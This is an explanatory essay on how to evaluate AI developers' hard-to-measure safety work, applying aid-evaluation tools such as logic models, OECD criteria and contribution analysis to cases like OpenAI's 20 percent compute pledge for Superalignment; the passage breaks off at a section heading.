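# Evaluating the Intangible Safety Contributions of AI Developers

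## What is an intangible safety contribution?

AI developers are the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models. They do some of their safety work on their own products, but they also publish research, help write standards, and negotiate with governments and one another. An intangible safety contribution is work that affects safety by changing what other people know, expect or do, so nobody can measure its effect on the developer's own product.

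Suppose a developer adds a filter to its chatbot to block requests for help with making weapons. A tester sends 1,000 such requests and the filter blocks 950, a block rate of 95 percent. (All figures here are illustrative.) The developer then publishes a paper describing the method behind the filter. The paper itself has no block rate, and it adds nothing if nobody uses the method. If a rival that receives 20,000 harmful requests a month adopts the method and raises its block rate from 80 to 95 percent, the paper adds 3,000 blocked requests a month. But if the rival would have reached 95 percent anyway, the paper again adds nothing. The paper's value therefore depends on facts about the rival that can't be learned from the paper.

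The difference is partly one of degree. A user whom the filter blocks may find the same help elsewhere, so even a block rate doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. But a tester with access to the product can at least find out how often the filter blocks users.

### Research, norms and diplomacy

Shared research is knowledge that a developer gives away, for example as a paper, a test or a tool. A typical case is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) argues that companies may use intellectual property to restrict such advances for a time, but that the knowledge eventually influences practice across the field.

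Setting norms and standards means changing what developers expect of each other, or what a written rule requires of them. One example is safety frameworks, which are policies developers publish to link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks, and another 13 companies had signalled that they would publish theirs by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later assessed twelve. It is hard to determine whether the early publishers caused the others to publish.

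Diplomacy is negotiation with governments and rivals. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination between companies antitrust law allows. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the request as evidence that fear of antitrust action may deter such coordination even where the fear is unfounded. A developer that makes such a request hopes to enable agreements that do not exist yet.

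One piece of work can belong under more than one heading. Felstead lists several ways developers can collaborate, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted cross-testing and published findings in 2025. Such an exercise produces research, requires two competitors to agree on terms, and gives other companies a practice to copy. An evaluator does better to track each effect separately than to argue over which heading applies.

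Outsiders have an economic reason to take an interest in this work. Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a possible public good, meaning something everyone can use without leaving less for others. A company that pays for safety work bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, while its competitors can benefit without paying. Markets may therefore supply too little safety work.

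Norms and diplomacy work through expectations as well. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark argue that developers are more likely to take precautions when they are confident that competitors will do the same. In their account, the decision depends on trust and on how much a careful company loses if another cuts corners. They give the example of electronics manufacturers, which had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that complied lost little if a competitor elsewhere kept using lead. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting developers as willing cooperators, but the mechanism does not depend on anyone's good intentions. It implies that part of a norm's effect is on the beliefs of managers at competing firms, which are hard to observe.

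A safety contribution is intangible when no one can count how much safety it brings, though the work itself can be concrete. For instance, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted safety papers from three developers. It took the papers on company websites and those whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. Anyone can also count the signatures on a pledge, though both kinds of count have flaws.

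### From staff hours to reduced risk

The logic model is a standard tool for evaluating aid and social programmes whose effects appear far from where the work began. It sets out the chain from resources to results. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, an American charity, wrote its *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) for the projects it funds. The guide's model has five steps: inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. These steps form a series of if-then statements. If the programme has the resources, it can carry out the activities; if it carries out the activities, it will deliver the outputs; and so on through to impact.

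Here is the chain for a hypothetical developer that builds and gives away a test of whether a model meaningfully helps someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

| Step | In the example | What must hold for the next step to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Five researchers for six months, about 5,200 staff hours, plus computing time | The researchers have the skill, and access to a capable enough model |
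| Activities | They write questions with biologists and try them on several models | The test separates dangerous models from harmless ones |
| Outputs | A paper, a set of questions and the code to run them | Other developers hear of the test, trust it and can afford to run it |
| Outcomes | Two rivals run the test before release; one finds that its model fails and adds safeguards | The safeguards work, and would-be attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere |
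| Impact | The risk of a deliberate epidemic falls | |

The right-hand column lists assumptions, which the OECD and the Islamic Development Bank (2024) define in their joint glossary of evaluation terms as the conditions needed for the cause-and-effect links between levels to hold. If any one of them is false, the work does not have its intended effect. For example, if the rivals cannot afford to run the test, the 5,200 hours will have produced a good paper without reducing risk.

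The developer's control largely ends at the outputs. Nigel Simister's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (INTRAC, 2023), a short guide for charities, defines outputs as what an organisation delivers and largely controls, impact as lasting or significant change in people's lives, and outcomes as everything in between. It compares an organisation that performs eye operations with one that trains surgeons at a partner hospital. Patients' sight improves in both cases, but training adds a step, because the surgeons must then operate well. The filter is like the eye operations, and the published method is like the training.

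Simister also notes that the same event can be an output for one organisation and an outcome for another, which matters a good deal among competing companies. When a rival runs the pathogen test, the developer that wrote the test can claim an outcome and the rival can claim an output of its own safety programme. Both claims are fair, but adding them together counts one safety gain twice.

Most of the practical evidence comes from outcomes. Simister gives the example of a project that hands out seeds. If the farmers have not planted them, staff know early on that living standards will not rise, and they can change course. A developer can likewise find out within months whether anyone has run its test. Impact may never be observable in this field, since when an epidemic does not happen, there is no record of what prevented it. An evaluator will usually have to infer impact from the earlier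 steps, and should say so.

Choosing when to evaluate a contribution is also difficult. The Kellogg Foundation expects short-term outcomes within one to three years, longer-term outcomes within four to six, and impact within about seven to ten. On that schedule, OpenAI's July 2019 essay on cooperation has only just become old enough to be judged on its impact. Those periods suit community projects, but a test written for one generation of AI models may need replacing well before year seven. An evaluator of AI work should therefore probably look for outcomes sooner and not assume that early uptake will last.

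### Six criteria borrowed from aid

A logic model describes what should happen but doesn't show how good the result was. To judge that, evaluators most often use criteria from the Development Assistance Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The committee set out five criteria in 1991 and defined the terms in a glossary in 2002. In December 2019 it adopted new definitions and added a sixth criterion, coherence. The OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) gives a short question for each criterion. The right-hand column below rewrites these as questions about a developer.

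| Criterion | The OECD's question | The question for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "Is the intervention doing the right things?" | Does the work address a risk that matters to people outside the company, and does it still do so as models change? |
| Coherence | "How well does the intervention fit?" | Does it match the developer's own conduct, and does it add to what others already do? |
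| Effectiveness | "Is the intervention achieving its objectives?" | Did the people the developer set out to influence do what it hoped? |
| Efficiency | "How well are resources being used?" | Could the same staff and computing power have bought more safety elsewhere, and did the work arrive in time? |
| Impact | "What difference does the intervention make?" | Did risk or harm change in a lasting way, for better or worse? |
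| Sustainability | "Will the benefits last?" | Would others keep up the practice if the developer stopped paying for it or changed its mind? |

The OECD uses "intervention" to mean whatever the evaluator is judging, from a single project to a whole institution. Its definition of coherence includes consistency with the norms an organisation has itself accepted. A developer that campaigns for testing before release and then skips the test on its own model fails this part of the definition, however good the campaign. Evaluators judge efficiency against feasible alternatives, so a low price proves little by itself. For a developer, the obvious alternative is to spend the money on its own safeguards.

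Impact includes negative and unintended effects. This matters more for AI than for most aid projects because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety measures also make AI systems more capable. An evaluator has to count any such capability gains against the safety benefits before calling the impact good. For a developer's safety work, sustainability means how long the net benefits continue and has no environmental sense.

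Applying these criteria to AI developers is an adaptation, but one the OECD leaves room for. Its 2019 text allows for evaluating private companies and includes "normative work" among the things that can be evaluated, and its *Purpose and use of the guidance* describes the criteria as deliberately broad. In the closest published work, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) has a category for effectiveness but scores governments, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies under six headings of its own.

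The OECD's six evaluation criteria fit intangible safety contributions loosely in places. Effectiveness is measured against an objective, and a research paper may not have one that an outsider could check. The evaluator then has to reconstruct the objective, and a generous reconstruction will make the work look more effective than it was. Relevance refers to beneficiaries, so it is simple enough to apply when a project serves one village but much harder when the beneficiaries are everyone a future model might harm. A developer may also profit from a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs itself. Such a rule may still be good, but the developer's gain is a reason to ask whose priorities the work served. The OECD warns against applying all six criteria mechanically, and an evaluator with a narrow question may need only two or three.

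Effectiveness, impact and sustainability are the easiest to confuse, but the same work can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a developer sets out to persuade five rivals to test their models for skill at cyberattacks before release. Within a year all five are running the tests, so the work is fully effective. But the models that criminals use come from a sixth company, and the number of attacks does not change, so the work has almost no impact. In the third year one of the five drops the test to save a few weeks before a launch. The others see no reason to accept a delay that a competitor avoids, and they stop testing too, so the work is not sustainable either.

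In the opposite case, all five rivals refuse, so the campaign fails to meet its own goal. But an official who followed the argument writes the same test into the rules for selling AI systems to government, where it catches a dangerous model and stays in force for years. The campaign's effectiveness is poor, while its impact and sustainability are good. A single overall grade would hide what happened in either case.

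### Who uses such a judgment

The OECD names two purposes for evaluation, accountability and learning, and the weight of each criterion shifts with the decision at hand.

Regulators have to decide how far to rely on the policies companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes new legislation that already treats company frameworks as accountability mechanisms and builds them into reporting requirements. Regulators should give sustainability heavy weight, because a company can rewrite its own policy. If the benefit depends on the company's goodwill, that is an argument for putting the requirement into law.

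A funder of safety research can build on a developer's work or pay someone independent to do it differently. The choice depends largely on what evaluators call additionality, because money spent on something the developer was about to do anyway achieves very little. In the glossary of the OECD and the Islamic Development Bank, the term covers work that is larger, better or quicker than it would otherwise have been, or that would not have happened at all.

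Coherence may be the most useful criterion for people deciding whether to join, stay at or leave a developer, or to press it for changes, since they can compare its public contributions with what they see inside. An investor deciding whether to put money in, and on what terms, wants to know whether the company's reputation for safety rests on anything that would survive an accident or a change of management. A standard the company promoted may also bind it later, so the standard is a possible cost to estimate as well as a point in the company's favor.

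Rivals must decide whether to take a costly precaution in the belief that others are taking it too, a choice that Askell, Brundage and Clark described. Rivals have good reason to discount a competitor's claims about its own conduct. A credible outside judgment that the competitor runs the test, and would be slow to abandon it, could persuade them to take the precaution.

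## Where does counting inputs and outputs fail?

Most evaluations of safety work begin with counting because it is easy and applies the same measures to every company. Anyone can list a developer's safety papers, safety staff and signed commitments, then do the same for its competitors. A company can dispute an expert's opinion of its research more easily than the number of papers it published last year.

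A count of zero is often the most informative, because a zero early in a logic model rules out any later effect by that route. If a developer claims that its test has made other companies' models safer, but no other company has run the test or acted on its results, the claim is false however good the test is. We can conclude much less from a high count, because twenty papers could have a large effect on safety or none.

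### Quiet years and shared credit

Prevented harms leave no record, and when a harm is rare, even years of waiting reveal little about whether a developer's work prevented it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack was 2 percent a year, and a developer's work either halved that chance or did nothing. (The figures in this and later worked examples are illustrative.) The probability of ten years without an attack is about 90 percent if the work succeeded and about 82 percent if it did nothing. An evaluator who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after ten years without an attack, raise the probability of success only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The problem is smaller for common harms such as fraud, where a fall from 2,000 cases a year to 1,000 would stand out.

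Even when a change is visible, several actors may have caused it. Suppose a testing rule needed support from both developers A and B to pass. Each can truthfully claim that the rule would not exist without its support, so adding up their claims counts the rule twice. Now suppose both supported the rule, but support from either one would have been enough. The rule would have passed without A or without B, so neither can claim to have made the difference, and the same method counts zero rules even though one passed.

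In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that no successful advocacy campaign is the work of a single organisation. Their main example is the American health care reform of 2010, which owed something both to academics at Dartmouth College who studied costs and to political organisers who weren't working on health care in particular. Evaluators of AI developers face the same difficulty. Separating one developer's contribution from everyone else's requires a causal method, which counting inputs and outputs does not provide.

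### Effort and effect out of proportion

Effects can also arrive years after the work. Teles and Schmitt point to the slow persuasion and litigation that preceded the 2010 repeal of the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. An evaluator who counted results in most of the years before the repeal would have found costs but few results. A developer might draft a standard in 2026 that no government wants until an accident in 2031. An evaluator who finds no uptake so far therefore can't conclude that there will never be any.

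Norms add a further complication because they often spread by thresholds. In the model the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, each person joins in once enough others have, and people differ in how many others they need to see. Suppose ten developers are deciding whether to delay releases for a safety test. One will do it regardless. Two will follow once two others have, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, and so on up to nine others. Only the first developer runs the test, because none of the rest will follow just one.

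Two of the developers were waiting for two others to adopt the test. Suppose a campaigner now persuades one of them to adopt it after only one other has. That makes two adopters, so the next developer joins, and so on until all ten have adopted, nine of them as a result of the campaign. If the campaigner had instead persuaded the most reluctant developer to adopt after eight others rather than nine, nothing would have changed, even if the campaign had involved the same number of meetings and cost the same.

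Counting adopters also makes it easy to credit the wrong campaign. Suppose the developer that needed to see three others adopt had originally needed five, and a campaign a year earlier had persuaded it to accept three. That earlier campaign produced no adopters at the time, but without it the later cascade would have stopped at three developers instead of ten.

Real politics is messier than this, but its results are also out of proportion to the inputs. Teles and Schmitt compare health care reform with the campaign for a US law to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits. Both campaigns had money, years of preparation and business support. Congress passed the health law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They acknowledge that the difference may have been mainly luck.

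Counting also treats every item as a gain, even though some are losses. Teles and Schmitt warn that a modest law can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, exhaust the people who campaigned for it, and mobilise opponents. A developer that wins a weak testing rule may therefore have prevented a strong one, but the weak rule would still be counted as an achievement.

It can be hard to tell whether a pause in training is a gain or a loss for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on the American site TechCrunch. The two delays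 can't be compared by length alone because they affected different stages of development. Whether either one reduced risk also depends on what rivals did in the meantime. A delay could even have increased risk if a less careful company used the time to take the lead. OpenAI said it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

### Work that outsiders cannot see

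Some of the most useful safety work may be confidential. A developer that discovers how to get past a rival's safeguards does the most good by telling the rival privately. Publishing the method would raise the developer's paper count but also help attackers. However, a developer that has done nothing can also say that its best work is secret, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

Outside assessors with access to a company can find some of what counting misses. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence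 behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A count of outputs will include two reports, however much evidence they contain and whatever OpenAI fixed because of the visit.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

Inputs are also hard to audit. The best-known case is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a new team to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, in practice time on specialised chips. The announcement gave no figure for how much compute OpenAI had secured.

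OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that its compute budget never came close to 20 percent and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". In September 2024, William Saunders (2024), a former employee, told the US Senate in written testimony that the leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed.

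Meanwhile, in the *Letter to OpenAI* published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators asked what share of its compute the company was giving to safety research, if not 20 percent. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to give 20 percent to safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

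The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was not necessarily for Superalignment alone. But "safety efforts across the entire company" is a much broader category than the stated purpose, which was to solve the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models.

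Kahn's sources and OpenAI may therefore both be right, since the sources could be describing one team's budget while OpenAI was adding up the work of many teams. One source told Kahn that the company never clearly explained how to calculate the 20 percent, and listed several possible readings. The table applies these readings to an imaginary company with 1,000 chips when it makes the pledge and 10,000 in the fourth year. The last row is a reading that Altman's wording permits, since his post did not repeat the words "secured to date".

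| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety in year one | Chips for safety in year four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the original chips every year | 200 | 200 |
| 5 percent of the original chips every year | 50 | 50 |
| 1 percent of the original chips for three years, then 17 percent | 10 | 170 |
| 20 percent of whatever the company has, for all safety work | at least 200 | 2,000 |

In the first year, the most generous reading requires at least twenty times as many chips as the least generous. A company with 1,000 chips could give its safety researchers ten and still say it was on schedule. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know the total, the period and which projects count, and OpenAI had not published any of these in enough detail.

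The same percentage appeared again in August 2026 with a different meaning. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its riskiest AI work added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If that work used a tenth of a company's compute, the monitoring would add about 2 percent to the company's total. The Spanish technology site Xataka ran a headline about AI companies devoting 20 percent of their resources to alignment, but the article, *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, explained that the figure was not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Comparing the 2023 and 2026 percentages would therefore mean comparing a promise about research with the running cost of a safeguard.

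### When a measure becomes a target

Counting also fails because rewarding a measure changes the behaviour of the people being measured. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell put forward in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in a later paraphrase: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

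These measures can become misleading without anyone lying. The number of safety papers a company publishes is a rough guide to how much safety research it does, as long as the count isn't rewarded. If a high count starts to attract recruits and praise, a research team has a reason to split one result into four short papers, which quadruples the count without telling readers anything more. A developer can similarly meet a compute pledge by relabelling existing work. If it uses 8 percent of its compute for alignment research and 12 percent for keeping its chatbot polite, it can report 20 percent for "safety" without changing how it uses any of its compute. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's broader wording in 2024 had any such effect.

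A proposal that OpenAI's leaders made in late 2026 carries a similar risk. They want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with evidence of adequate safeguards required before a model passes each set level. InfoCom reports that they favour basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer that wanted to stay below a limit could therefore improve its models' reasoning without changing their perplexity. Nobody has had a reason to do this yet, because the limits do not exist. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot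 verify them.

### Three developers, three rankings

The choice of what to count can reverse a ranking of developers. Suppose developer A publishes 20 safety papers in a year, and no other company uses any of them. Developer B publishes two, and five rivals adopt the method in one of them. Developer C publishes five papers on a large budget, and one rival adopts one of its methods. The order is A, C, B by number of papers and B, C, A by number of rivals using their work.

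| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety research | $10 million | $4 million | $15 million |
| Papers | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Rivals that adopt a method | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Rank by spending | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank by papers | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank by uptake | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B spends the least and publishes the fewest papers, but its work is adopted the most. Combining the measures only partly helps. A looks the most efficient at $500,000 per paper, compared with $2 million for B and $3 million for C. Per adoption, B spends $800,000 and C spends $15 million, while A's cost can't be calculated because it has no adoptions.

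Uptake is the best of the three measures here because it reflects what other companies did, but it doesn't measure safety. If four of B's five adopters were about to introduce an equivalent method anyway, B changed the behaviour of only one rival, and C may have done the same. B's five adopters might also be small companies, while C's single adopter serves half the market. A's papers may have helped in ways nobody recorded, for instance by showing other researchers which ideas don't work.

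One year of results also depends heavily on luck. Suppose each paper has a 5 percent chance of being taken up by a rival, independently of the others. A, with 20 papers, will then have no uptake in about 36 percent of years, while B, with two papers, will have at least one success in about 10 percent of years. So A's zero and B's success could come from equally good research teams.

### Judging the advocate instead of the result

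Teles and Schmitt advised charitable foundations that fund policy campaigns to evaluate the campaigners rather than individual campaigns. Most campaigns fail, some succeed by chance, and a tactic that worked once stops working when opponents learn to counter it. Past results are therefore a poor guide to which tactic to fund next. They argue that a better guide is "strategic capacity", the ability to notice when political conditions shift, understand the opposition and adapt.

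Teles and Schmitt want this judged by evaluators who know the field well. These evaluators read the organisation's work, watch how it responds when a plan fails, and ask others in the field whom they listen to. Teles and Schmitt compare the job to that of an intelligence analyst, who has to combine sources that are all unreliable in different ways. They also advise funders to spread their money over many bets and judge the results together over as long a period as they can.

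An evaluator of AI developers could focus less on whether a particular standard passed and more on how the company behaves over several years. The evaluator might look at whether the company's policy staff understand the technical work, whether it drops proposals that turn out to be mistaken, and whether officials seek its advice when it has nothing to sell. This approach suits work on norms and diplomacy particularly well, because results there are rare and depend on many people.

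Teles and Schmitt's approach is harder to apply to AI developers, however. A foundation normally picks organisations whose aims it shares, so it welcomes greater skill. A developer also has commercial aims, and may use the same skill to weaken a rule that would cost it money. An evaluator therefore has to judge what a company is trying to achieve as well as how skilled it is. Teles and Schmitt also assume an organisation stable enough to have a long record. Superalignment lasted less than a year, and Kahn's sources said that after its co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence inside OpenAI to argue for its compute. A favourable judgment of the team in 2023 would soon have been out of date.

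### What fills the gap without measures

The main objection to relying on judgment is that evaluators who count nothing fall back on reputation, which a company can improve through public relations. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge some of the danger, noting that advocates have strong incentives to overstate their own importance, that competitors may judge one another too harshly, and that friends may be too generous. The same problems arise in AI, where the people best placed to judge a developer's safety work often work for a competitor or used to work for the developer. Readers can't check an expert's sense of who matters the way they can recount the papers in a table.

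Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation, an American charity, argued for measurement in a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They say they have evaluated scores of advocacy grants using logic models and targets agreed in advance. Their main example is The New Teacher Project, which campaigned to change how American schools assess teachers. For one of its reports, they expected media coverage first and downloads later. The US education secretary had cited an earlier report in a speech, which they call clear and objective evidence of impact.

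The example shows the weakness of their position as well as its appeal. The citation is easy to verify, but the secretary may already have held the same view and wanted a report to support it. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles gave report downloads as an example of a "vanity metric", a number that makes an organisation look successful but from which it learns little. He added that he was not "a complete measurement nihilist". He accepts measurement that helps an organisation improve, but worries that it turns into auditing once a funder starts looking at the figures.

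So the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Other evaluators who replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that advocacy is different, and said that they help clients spell out their assumptions about how change will happen, then check which ones were wrong. Long-run judgment also needs some counting, because an evaluator who keeps no record can't notice a pattern of failure. If developer A publishes 100 more papers and nobody adopts any of them, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. With a 5 percent chance of adoption per paper, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

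The most useful part of the Walton approach may be its requirement that each target state, before work begins, who will do something, what will change, by when, by how much, and how anyone will know. OpenAI's pledge gave a percentage and a four-year period, but it did not specify which teams counted or how much compute was due each year, and it gave outsiders no way to check. If OpenAI had named a quantity of compute for each year, listed the qualifying projects and let an auditor see the records, Kahn would not have needed six anonymous sources to investigate whether the company was keeping its promise. Even then, an auditor could have confirmed only that the researchers received the chips, not that their work made anyone safer.

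## How can a change be traced to one developer?

Suppose developer A publishes a safety framework in January, and its rival, developer B, publishes a similar one in September. A claims that B followed its example. The order of events fits that claim, but B may have started drafting its framework before January, or a government may have asked both companies for one. The same doubt applies to actual companies that published frameworks early.

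An evaluator can ask how much of a change developer A caused (attribution), or whether A helped to cause it at all, alongside other factors (contribution).

Attribution usually requires a comparison. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) describes an evaluation of a programme that supported private firms in Ethiopia. The evaluators surveyed firms with and without support, compared their profit growth, and fed a low and a high estimate into a model of the economy to get a range for the number of jobs created. But they couldn't rule out that the programme had picked firms that would have done better anyway. Evaluating AI developers is harder, because there are few rivals to compare and nearly all of them can read A's framework on the day it appears.

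### Building a contribution story

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked with the country's auditor-general, developed contribution analysis for cases where an experiment is impractical. He set out six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief for an agricultural research initiative. Applied to A and B, they look like this:

1. Set out the problem. The evaluator decides which causal question to answer, how confident the answer has to be, and what else could have caused the change. A regulator who might rely on A's example instead of writing a rule needs more confidence than a journalist does. Mayne also recommends checking here whether the activity was large enough to have plausibly mattered.
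2. Develop a theory of change, which is a logic model with the assumptions and risks written in at each link. Here, B's managers read A's framework, decide they need one, find staff who can write it, and publish. One risk is that B's managers decide A has already reassured the public, so they needn't bother.
3. Gather the existing evidence on results, assumptions and other influences. This might include publication dates, B's public statements and any requests from governments.
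4. Assemble the story and look for its weak links. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from an evaluation consultancy, recommends asking at this stage what else might have caused the change. In the example the dates are solid, but B's reason for acting is a guess.
5. Seek more evidence where the story is weak, for instance by interviewing people who used to work at B.
6. Revise the story. If the interviews reveal that a large customer had demanded a framework, the customer goes into the story and A's part in it shrinks. The evaluator may then return to an earlier step.

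Mayne would accept that A contributed if the theory was sound, A did the work, the expected results followed, and the evaluator had examined the other influences. He lets evaluators check only the first steps if previous research has established that the later ones follow. In a vaccination programme, for example, they can count vaccinations and infer immunity. Nobody has shown with similar confidence that a published safety framework leads to fewer accidents, so evidence that B copied A does not yet show that anyone is safer.

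The method has been most informative where research influenced practice indirectly. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, an online guide, summarises an evaluation of two forestry research centres working in six Congo Basin countries. The evaluators interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They found that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. Someone counting citations in research papers could easily have missed both.

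An evaluator can't do that much work for every paper a developer publishes, and has to choose the claims that matter most. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of 53 publications, quotes two experienced practitioners who said they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal issues.

A finding that A contributed also doesn't show that the change depended on A. In his later work Mayne treated an intervention as one part of a "causal package", a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the change. Another package might have produced the same change. Suppose A's framework led B to publish its own in September, but a government order would have forced B to publish in December anyway. A contributed, but only by making B publish three months earlier.

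### Starting from the change

Contribution analysis follows the effects of an activity, while outcome harvesting starts with a change that has already happened and works backwards to find out who influenced it. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012), a guide for the Ford Foundation, compares the method to forensic science. The evaluator first agrees on useful questions with the people who will use the answers, then drafts descriptions of changes from documents. The evaluator revises these descriptions with the people who claim to have influenced the changes and checks them with independent informants, then analyses the results and helps the users act on them.

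A description has to state who changed what, when and where, and what the claimant did to influence it. In one of the guide's examples, the Palestinian Authority revived an employment fund in 2009. The contribution campaigners claimed included publishing a research report in 2007, mobilising 1.2 million people in 2008, and helping to secure money for the fund. In another example, a draft credits a report with inspiring a new women's fund. In the margin, the evaluator asks who created the fund, when and where, and whether the claimant did anything more active than publish.

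A change of attitude counts only with evidence of changed behaviour, so "B takes safety more seriously since reading A's framework" would not qualify. "In September B began testing its models for skill at designing pathogens before release" would qualify. A decision by B not to release a dangerous model would also qualify, although Wilson-Grau and Britt note that people find it awkward to describe non-events as changes.

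This approach suits research particularly well because a paper's most important use may be one its authors never expected. If an insurer starts using A's pathogen test to set premiums, an evaluator following A's own plan might not look for this use. An evaluator using this approach also asks about harmful outcomes, such as a company using A's published test to make a dangerous model more capable.

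The obvious weakness is that the evaluator depends on the claimants, who usually know most about what they did and also want credit for it. Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest warning them that a list of only positive outcomes will look untrustworthy or suggest that they take too few risks. They also call for confirmation from people outside the organisation who know about the change. Guidance from Outcome Harvesting (2025) adds that someone sufficiently independent of the programme should lead these checks when the outcomes come from routine monitoring, and that it can be worth doing them while the informants are still reachable. The best informant for A's claim would be a manager at B, who may not want to admit to copying a competitor.

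Harvesting also captures few failures. If A lobbied ten rivals and one changed its policy, the harvest contains only that one success. An evaluator who wants to know how good A is at persuading rivals has to find the nine failures separately.

### Four tests for a causal claim

The least certain part of A's case is why B acted. Process tracing is a method for investigating this kind of question within a single case. The evaluator lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for this evidence, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it.

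Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a claim slightly more or less likely. If company B's framework cites company A's, for example, it is slightly more likely that A influenced B. The evidence is weak because companies also cite documents that didn't influence them, and may copy without citing.

A hoop test can rule out a claim but does little to confirm it. If B's board had approved its final text in December, A's January publication could not have caused that decision. If the board approved it after January, A's claim is still possible but unproven. Ton and colleagues describe this kind of check on dates as a straightforward way to discard an explanation.

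A smoking gun, such as an email in which B's chief executive writes "we need one of these because A has one," would strongly support the claim. Failing to find one weakens the claim only slightly, because most such decisions leave no email that blunt.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Complete and candid minutes of B's decision might provide such a test, because they would record A's framework as the reason if and only if it was. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence this good.

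Collier cautions against treating the four categories rigidly, since the same document can be a stronger or weaker test depending on what the evaluator already knows. In a 2019 addendum he endorsed later work showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, B may have acted both because of A's framework and because a customer demanded it. Proof of the customer's demand would then be weak evidence against A's claim.

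### Putting numbers on the evidence

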